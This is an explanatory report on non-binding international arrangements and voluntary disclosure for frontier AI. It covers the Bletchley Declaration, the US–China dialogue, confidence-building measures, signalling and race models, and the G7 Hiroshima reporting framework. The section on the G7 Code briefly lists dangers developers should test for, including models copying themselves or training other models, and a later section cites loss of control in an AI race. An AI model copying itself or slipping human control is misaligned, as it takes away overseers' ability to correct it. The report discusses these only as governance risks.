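# Non-Binding International Dialogue and Voluntary Disclosure on Frontier AI

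## What counts as a non-binding arrangement on frontier AI

Non-binding arrangements on frontier AI are the declarations, talks, voluntary reports and warning channels that governments use to deal with one another over the most powerful AI systems without taking on duties under international law. They range from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union set out a shared view of the risks, to the channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up. A state that breaks such an understanding may damage its reputation or lose later cooperation, but no court can force it to comply.

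"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a narrower definition: models trained with more computing power than any before them, which may also pose significant risks to national security. Regulators like to use computing power as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and gives 10²⁶ as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024, which governments meant to raise over time. Belfield concedes that computing power becomes a less useful measure if developers learn to get the same abilities from less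 computation.

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on terminology. Before their September 2026 talks, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected the two sides to try to agree on basics such as what defines a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After the talks, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called the same dialogue an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not for machines that outthink people.

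### Treaties, political texts and voluntary practices

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States began signing it in September 2024. By mid-June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, from the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so all three were still missing.

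Diplomats call a text "politically binding" when states put their names to its commitments and accept only embarrassment as the consequence of breaking them. The phrase is confusing because such a text, like the Bletchley Declaration, is legally non-binding.

A state or company can follow a voluntary practice without promising anything to anyone. One such practice is voluntary disclosure, which means publishing or handing over information without a legal obligation to do so. For example, OpenAI published a "system card" for GPT-4 in March 2023, though no treaty required it. A system card describes what a model is for, where it fails, and what happened during red teaming, when testers deliberately tried to make it misbehave.

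The legal line between treaties and other arrangements is hard to draw, and the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is working on it. In June 2026, Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented a provisional definition of a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding legal effects under international law. The drafters included "as such" because a non-binding text can still help to interpret a treaty, and can bind a participant under its own domestic law. They also avoided treaty vocabulary, calling states "participants" rather than "parties".

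This definition excludes two kinds of arrangement that matter a good deal for AI. It leaves out company pledges because the Commission excluded private entities. It also leaves out spoken understandings, such as one that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026. He said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement.

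Whether an arrangement is legally binding does not determine whether it includes verification, an agreed procedure by which one party can establish whether another's statements are true. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspectorate, while the Stockholm Document of 1986, which was not a treaty, let European states inspect one another's military activities on the ground. Governments could therefore attach verification to a non-binding text on AI, but they have mostly chosen not to.

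### Why governments choose non-binding forms

One advantage of non-binding arrangements is speed, since treaties take years to negotiate and AI changes in the meantime. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) counts this difficulty among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which evolved over decades. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) adds that informal measures need fewer negotiators, which makes bargaining easier, and that they can start small and become formal rules later.

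Non-binding arrangements don't need ratification, which saves time and removes a veto. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, but can join a declaration without anyone's approval. Non-binding texts can also be kept secret, whereas the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties for publication. A government that would never open its laboratories to a rival can still join a dialogue in which it chooses what to reveal.

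Non-binding arrangements are also easy to leave. Shoker and colleagues treat this as an attraction, since governments that hesitate to stake their full credibility on a treaty may accept something they can revise or drop. But such arrangements can also lapse when a government changes. The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that channel did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming team to continue the talks but found little interest, as he recalls in Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The talks stopped without anyone having to denounce a treaty or explain a withdrawal.

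Governments also give up a basis for complaint under a non-binding arrangement. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lying is easier when there are no agreed rules to cite in legal retaliation or in naming and shaming. A vague promise makes this worse, because the accused state can always say it meant something else.

### From Helsinki to AI

Most current proposals descend from the confidence-building measure (CBM), a Cold War idea. A CBM is a step such as a notification, a data exchange or a hotline, meant to keep rivals from misreading each other without limiting what they may build. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states formalised the concept and promised, among other things, 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than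 25,000 troops. The signatories wrote into the Act that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty.

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) proposed such measures for military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre then listed specific options in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They feared accidental war more than an arms race. For example, a drone might do something its commanders never intended, and an enemy might assume it was following orders. Their suggestions included talks between militaries, a code of conduct, openness about how armed forces test AI, marks on vehicles to show how autonomous they are, zones closed to autonomous systems, and a pledge that only humans will decide on nuclear launch. Their main proposal was an "international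 autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 accord by which the American and Soviet navies stopped harassing each other's ships at close quarters.

Under that last proposal, a rival could get some evidence of compliance by watching where a drone flies and whether it fires, even though it cannot read the drone's code. A foreign observer has nothing comparable to watch when a language model is tested in a data centre. Horowitz and Scharre also acknowledged the risk of relying on a code of conduct: a state that holds back its own programme because it trusts the other side's word is exposed if the other side cheats.

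The step from drones to frontier models came in 2023, when OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The proceedings, by Shoker and colleagues, propose these measures:

- crisis hotlines, on which a government can ask who or what caused an event
- incident sharing, covering accidents and near misses
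- transparency reports, model cards and system cards
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people trace AI-made material to its source
- collaborative red teaming
- table-top exercises, in which participants act out a crisis
- shared datasets and evaluations, for instance collections of requests that a model ought to refuse

These measures differ from the Cold War ones mainly in who would carry them out. Soldiers and diplomats ran the earlier measures, but private companies build most frontier models, so much of this list depends on firms that foreign ministries do not control. The workshop did not settle what would count as an "incident", or why a country that feels behind should join. It also acknowledged that outsiders often cannot access the underlying model that a system card describes, and that rival states may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can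 do.

Shoker and colleagues hoped that safety work could be shared without revealing how to improve performance, because the two are largely separate lines of research. Horowitz and Scharre had been less sure, because better testing makes an adversary's military AI both safer and more effective. A government therefore has to decide whether it fears a rival's weapons more when they are reliable or unreliable. Shoker and colleagues' hope is easier to defend for a list of requests that a model should refuse than for advice on testing a targeting system.

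### What the present arrangements do

Current arrangements serve four purposes. Governments or companies use some to state principles or intentions. Officials use others to exchange views, usually in private. Organisations use a third group to report on their own conduct. One example is the Hiroshima reporting framework, the G7's voluntary questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. The fourth purpose is warning. An incident channel is a standing line that one government uses to alert or question another about a serious AI event.

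One negotiation can produce several non-binding arrangements. According to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (Mint, 2026), Bessent's aims for the US–China dialogue included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. The line was still a plan after the September summit. Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

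| Job | Arrangement | Date | Participants | What they disclose | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A shared view of the risks | No |
| Declare | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Each company's safety framework | No appointed checker |
| Declare | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | US, China | An intention to keep humans in control of nuclear use | No |
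| Declare | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | November 2026 | US, China | An intention to involve humans in major operations | No method announced |
| Discuss | Geneva talks | May 2024 | US, China | Views on risk, in private | No |
| Discuss | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025 | UN member states | National positions | No |
| Discuss | US–China AI (or "SI") dialogue | Agreed September 2026 | US, China | Views on risks and benefits | No method announced |
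| Report | Hiroshima reporting framework | Launched February 2025 | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Published answers to a questionnaire | No independent audit |
| Warn | US–China incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | US, China | Alerts of serious incidents, threshold not settled | No method announced |

The last column hardly varies. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

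### Official and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official dialogue, or Track 1, serving government representatives speak for their states. The Geneva meeting was Track 1, between officials from the National Security Council and State Department and a team from China's foreign ministry. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scientists, scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments. When serving officials also attend in a private capacity, the dialogue is usually called Track 1.5.

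Track 2 dialogue is low-risk because it commits nobody to anything, but Horowitz and Scharre note that this also limits what it can achieve. Participants can try out ideas that a minister could not voice without seeming to offer a concession, and some of them later enter government and apply what they learned. A misleading remark does less damage than it would in official talks, since everyone expects that a professor's views may differ from the state's. For the same reason, a rival learns less about policy from a professor's assurance than from a minister's.

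Even the minister's assurance may be worth little. Suppose one government tells another that a human approves every major military operation. It might say this even if it were false, because the statement is easy to make and the other government cannot inspect the command system. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, in contrast to a costly signal, which is an act that would hurt a sender with bad intentions more than one with good intentions. An example is admitting inspectors who would find whatever the sender had hidden. The listener's interpretation also depends on its threat perception, which is its view of what the danger is, how likely it is, and who or what causes it. A government that sees its rival as the main danger will interpret the assurance differently from one that worries mainly about AI. Almost everything in the table consists of statements that the other side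 cannot check, so the value of these arrangements depends on what an unchecked statement is worth to a rival.

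## How unverified statements can build or fail to build trust

A statement that nobody can check is evidence only if an honest speaker is more likely to make it than a dishonest one. This depends largely on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has information that a receiver lacks. The sender's message affects them both only through the action the receiver takes in response. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the message reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The more similar the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn.

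Rough statements can be credible even when exact ones are not. Suppose one government knows how severe a fault in a widely used AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The second government wants its response to match the severity, but the first always wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the second government believed exact figures, the first would inflate them, and the second would soon stop believing them. The first can still credibly call the fault "minor" if its severity is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. The second government then responds at the middle of the range, with 0.15 or 0.65. At a severity of exactly 0.3, the first government wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "minor", and above 0.3 the response to "serious", so it has no reason to lie.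 A third word would not be credible. If the first government wanted a response 0.25 stronger, even two words would not be credible, and the second would learn nothing from them.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything if both sides' interests coincide, but talk conveys no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Rivals in frontier AI fall between these extremes. Both lose from a catastrophic accident, but each would like the other to slow down more than it does itself. They would therefore probably believe each other's general warnings about risk more readily than each other's promises of restraint.

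Hostile words can carry more information than friendly ones. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a state that can respond to a perceived threat by arming, changing its alliances or striking first. Even a threat made without any accompanying action may provoke one of these responses, so talk alone can change what adversaries think of each other's intentions. A reassurance carries no such risk, and even a state that plans to race would want its rival to relax.

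### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.4 probability that its rival is cautious, meaning that the rival would hold back a dangerous AI system if it expected the same in return. An incautious rival would press ahead regardless. The rival then issues a reassuring statement. Every cautious rival would issue one, but so would nine in ten incautious rivals. By Bayes' rule, the government's new estimate is the share of reassuring statements that come from cautious rivals, which is (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.43, barely higher than the original 0.4.

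The rival could instead disclose something that harms its own interests, such as evidence of a serious flaw in its own model. If 70% of cautious rivals and 10% of incautious ones would do this, the disclosure raises the belief that the rival is cautious from 0.4 to 0.28 / 0.34, or about 0.82.

| What the rival does | Chance if cautious | Chance if incautious | Belief afterwards that it is cautious |
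|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a reassuring statement | 100% | 90% | 0.43 |
| Issues no statement | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| Makes a costly disclosure | 70% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Makes no costly disclosure | 30% | 90% | 0.18 |

Whether these changes matter depends on what the government stands to gain or lose. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to it, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint while the rival races 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 3p exceeds 1 + p, which happens when p is above 0.5. If cautious rivals hold back and incautious ones don't, p is the government's belief that the rival is cautious. At 0.43 the government races, as it would have done had it heard nothing, and at 0.82 it holds back.

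The listening government therefore benefits from the chance to see a disclosure, but not from the statement. With no information, it races and expects a payoff of 1.4. If it holds back after a disclosure and races after silence, it expects 1.62. But disclosure doesn't raise trust on average. The rival stays silent in 66% of cases, and the government's belief that the rival is cautious then drops to 0.18. Cautious rivals that kept quiet for other reasons account for 12 of those 66 percentage points, and they now look worse than they are.

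The example is also optimistic because it assumes that a cautious rival will hold back, when such a rival has its own doubts and may race out of fear. Even after a disclosure, restraint is the better choice only if at least 61% of cautious rivals would hold back (0.5 / 0.82 ≈ 0.61).

Changing the payoffs can encourage restraint as much as changing beliefs can. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten the racing states through war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home. They illustrate this by setting the value of mutual restraint at 10 and leaving the other three payoffs at 2, 1 and 0. The threshold for restraint then falls to one in nine, about 0.11, and the government in the example would hold back without hearing from its rival. Katzke and Futerman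 conclude that states could cooperate with checks that are far from perfect. This conclusion depends on the value of 10, and a state that sees little danger in a race would assign a much lower value.

### What makes a signal costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their statements credible. They can sink costs by doing something like mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater initial risk of war. Fearon also notes that real leaders don't always behave as this logic implies.

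Expense alone does not reassure a rival. A lavish summit costs a cautious host as much as an incautious one, so paying for it does not show which kind the host is. Tying hands, which means making a promise publicly so that voters or other domestic groups would punish the leader for breaking it, has a further problem when the leader promises restraint. A domestic audience that wants its country to win the AI race may instead punish the leader for keeping the promise.

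Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out and then test the version of this idea that Kydd developed in a 2005 book. Two states meet twice and each time choose whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other is benign, preferring mutual cooperation, or hostile, preferring to exploit a partner who cooperates. The outcome depends on how much is at stake in the first meeting compared with the second. If the first stakes are too low, a hostile state cooperates so that it can exploit its partner later. If they are too high, a benign state finds cooperation too risky. In between, only benign states cooperate, so they can recognise each other.

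The payoffs from the worked example show how wide that middle range is. A hostile state gets 3 for racing alone and 2 for mutual restraint, and a cautious state gets the reverse. Let t be the initial level of trust and α the ratio of the first stakes to the second.

- A hostile state that fakes restraint in the first meeting gives up α, and on average gains 2t in the second by exploiting a partner it has fooled. It stops faking once α is above 2t.
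- A benign state that holds back loses α(1 − 2t) on average in the first meeting if t is below 0.5, and gains 2t in the second. It holds back as long as α is below 2t / (1 − 2t).

At a trust level of 0.4, the stakes of the first step can be anywhere from 0.8 to 4 times those of the second. At 0.1, they have to be between 0.20 and 0.25 times those of the second. Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists, however deep the distrust, but two governments that distrust each other deeply would have to choose stakes within a very narrow range, with no way to measure the stakes or the trust.

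Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. In the second round, players in the benign role earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for defecting alone, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. As predicted, cooperation was a stronger sign that a player was benign when the first-round stakes were higher. Benign players' share of the cooperative moves rose from less than 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

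However, the players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When they began with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs of benign players ended in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar may not behave as governments do, but Yoder and Haynes designed the test to favor the theory. The players knew the probabilities and had no history of grievance, so the shortfall is discouraging for states that have neither advantage.

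### Why silence can give bad news away

Another line of theory offers more hope for voluntary disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Both papers assume that a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify whatever the speaker reveals.

Suppose that developers have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that each can prove its score for free. If outsiders assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. Outsiders can then infer that a silent developer has the lowest score, and the scores become known without a law requiring disclosure.

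The process stops part of the way down when publishing has drawbacks, such as revealing trade or military secrets. If those secrets are worth 20 points to their owner, a developer with a score of 40 would only break even by publishing, because its standing would rise 20 points from the silent group's average of 20. Developers with scores below 40 stay silent. If the secrets are worth 50 points or more, nobody publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from a developer's silence.

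The argument fails more completely if developers cannot prove their scores. A developer that scored 10 can then announce 95 as easily as one that scored 95, and disclosure becomes cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between lying without consequences and being unable to lie. Most voluntary reports on AI fall somewhere between these extremes because an employee may leak the truth or a customer may discover it, but a careful author can still leave out a great deal.

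Listeners also need to know that the speaker has evidence to withhold. A laboratory that never tested its model for a dangerous ability has no result to hide, although outsiders might reasonably fault it for not testing.

### When reassuring information exposes its owner

Between military rivals, the information that would reassure the other side is often dangerous to reveal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that could arm and another that could monitor it. A deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep to the deal. The more tempting it is to cheat, the more the monitoring must reveal.

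The problem arises only under the second condition, that the monitor learns more than whether the other side is complying. Coe and Vaynman find that if openness revealed only compliance, some deal would always be available, however great the temptation to cheat.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so they attributed the lack of evidence to skilful concealment. In effect, they treated Iraq's silence as an admission, an inference that follows from Grossman and Milgrom's argument. They were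 wrong because Iraq had another reason for secrecy.

Like inspections, voluntary reports can reveal more than their authors meant to disclose. An account of how well a model finds flaws in software would help a rival judge both the risk of an accident and what the model's owner could do in a cyberattack.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary, states need more intrusive checks when military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and those checks reveal more secrets when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. General-purpose AI has both problems, and Katzke and Futerman accept that states are unlikely to control AI as a whole. They are more hopeful about controlling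 a project to build superintelligence, because it would need enormous data centres that rivals could see for themselves and that a state could keep separate from the computers running its military AI. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

The arguments so far assume that information would help if states could get it safely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which information can do harm. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and it causes a disaster with a probability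 of 1 minus its safety level. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
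| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters little (μ = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that knows nothing about its position has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is weak, which will cut safety to make up the difference. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader can maintain a safety level of only its lead divided by e, so when e is 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster. In the second row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Since both rivals already know roughly how capable they are, the relevant comparison for disclosure is between private and public knowledge, and either can be safer.

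That result also depends on the assumption that luck does not affect who wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. In its model, the probability that state i beats state j is e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)), where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718), k is capability minus safety, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, and 99% of the time if m is 50. When states publish their capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, but those that find they are close cut corners on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive, so in other races public information is safer than private information.

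Nobody knows how decisive a small lead is in the race for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when a technology improves on an existing one, and less when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Frontier AI would seem to fit the first, more dangerous case if developers advance by enlarging existing models, but not if progress depends on an undiscovered method.

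Some evidence also goes against the reassuring half of their result, that states far apart will relax. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves brought larger immediate rewards and moved a player forward faster, but raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. Falling behind led players to take more risks. This result may not carry over to states, because the setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone. But it does suggest that telling a rival it is losing does not always calm it.

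The most recent theory favours openness. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down development at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research catches up, but if it is low, both firms race. Hiding progress makes pauses harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks an understanding to pause can build a larger lead before its competitor notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

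These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the two earlier models, each side chooses its level of safety once, so it can use news about its rival only to decide how hard to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, which gives each a reason not to provoke the other. Information about progress is therefore most useful to governments that have an understanding with each other to protect, and most dangerous to those already committed to a close race.

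A government could try to avoid the danger by describing how it tests its models without saying how capable they are. It would often find the two hard to separate, because the result of a test for dangerous abilities also measures capability.

### What talk can still do

Talk can help two sides coordinate when each would hold back if it expected the other to. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that almost certainly both prefer that neither acquire new weapons, with a small chance that either one wants to arm whatever the other does. That chance can be enough to make an arms race certain, because each side arms out of fear, or out of fear of the other's fear. If the two can talk first, even if talking has no direct effect on either side's payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely. This result requires the chance of meeting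 a state determined to arm to be small, whereas in the worked example the government puts the chance that its rival is incautious at 0.6.

Promises have another weakness in that example. A cautious government that has decided to race out of fear gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if the rival races as well. It therefore wants its rival to hold back, and has reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. Talk is more reliable on matters where neither side gains by misleading the other, such as whom to call in an emergency, what counts as a serious incident, or what a word means. Washington and Beijing have many such matters to settle, and use different names even for their own dialogue. Agreed definitions leave less room for evasion in later statements, though those statements may still be false.

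Talk can also correct honest mistakes if the listener has some reason to believe the correction. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped put speed ahead of safety in the Manhattan Project. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. A German denial during the war would not have helped, because Germany would have denied having a bomb programme whether or not it had one. A correction is more likely to be believed if it tells the listener how to check it. For example, if a government says that a runaway AI agent caused an intrusion, not its military, it can supply the times and addresses involved so that the other side can compare them with its own network records.

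## Voluntary company reports under the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima reporting framework is governments' main attempt to get AI developers to describe their safety practices in a common format. The G7 states (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) created it but do not report under it. Companies write the reports, and the OECD publishes them without checking their accuracy.

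### From the Code of Conduct to a published report

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. Later that year it produced the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which sets out 11 voluntary actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
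3. Publish what systems can do, where they fail and what people should use them for.
4. Share information and report incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Invest in security, including against insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks.
8. Give priority to research on safety and security.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease.
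10. Support international technical standards.
11. Manage training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Under the first action, the G7 lists dangers that developers should test for, including models that help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy themselves or train other models. A rival government would want to know about all of these dangers. But developers need only attend to them "as appropriate", and the G7 presents the whole Code as guidance to follow while governments work on more lasting rules.

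The G7 also promised in the Code to develop ways to monitor whether organisations follow it. It assigned this task to the OECD after a ministerial meeting in Trento in March 2024. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

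The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections on identifying risks, on managing risks and security, and on governance and incidents had eight questions each. The transparency section had five, the section on labelling AI content had two, and the sections on safety research and on wider social benefits had four each. Only one question called for a yes or no, and companies could answer the rest at any length.

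An organisation submitting its answers ticks a box to confirm that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The full report goes online, and the organisation's name and logo appear under a "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

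The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page if it finds that the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so someone else, such as a journalist, a customer or a former employee, would probably have to discover the problem.

### Whose developers can report

To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that works with the OECD), or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of principles first adopted in 2019. China meets none of these conditions, so developers based there cannot take part. The OECD's *Browse Reports* listed no reports from China at the end of November 2026, and therefore none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three of the country's leading developers.

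The scheme also excludes organisations from some countries that support the process. In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for supporting governments, with 49 countries and regions, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. By January 2026 the group had 57 countries and one region. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 members at that time whose organisations could not submit reports, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Nigeria. Exclusion is uncertain for three others, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, because the European Union's own adherence to the Recommendation may be enough to make their organisations eligible.

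Eligible developers can choose not to report. Neither Meta nor xAI, which both build frontier models in the United States, had filed a report by the end of November 2026. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force for the original questionnaire, fewer than half had submitted one when Bogen and colleagues wrote.

### What the first reports contained

Bogen and colleagues, who worked with the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American ones seven. Canadian and German organisations wrote two per country, and the other four reports came from South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than 10.

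The reports ran from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, and their length had little to do with an organisation's importance in frontier AI. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services firm, wrote 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea wrote 14 pages and Anthropic wrote 10, according to Bogen and colleagues' list.

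The organisations also differed in what they reported on. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. Eight wrote as developers of AI and six as deployers (organisations that use AI), while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A reader comparing two companies' testing may therefore find a general policy in one report and an account of a single product in the other.

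Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify. Companies described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not separate current practices from plans. The answers were general partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without explaining how. But the developers under the heaviest public scrutiny, which could have written the most, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own published documents.

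The study included a survey with 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group of respondents. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The team recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so respondents were probably more interested in AI governance than most potential users of the reports. Awareness among other potential users is likely to be lower.

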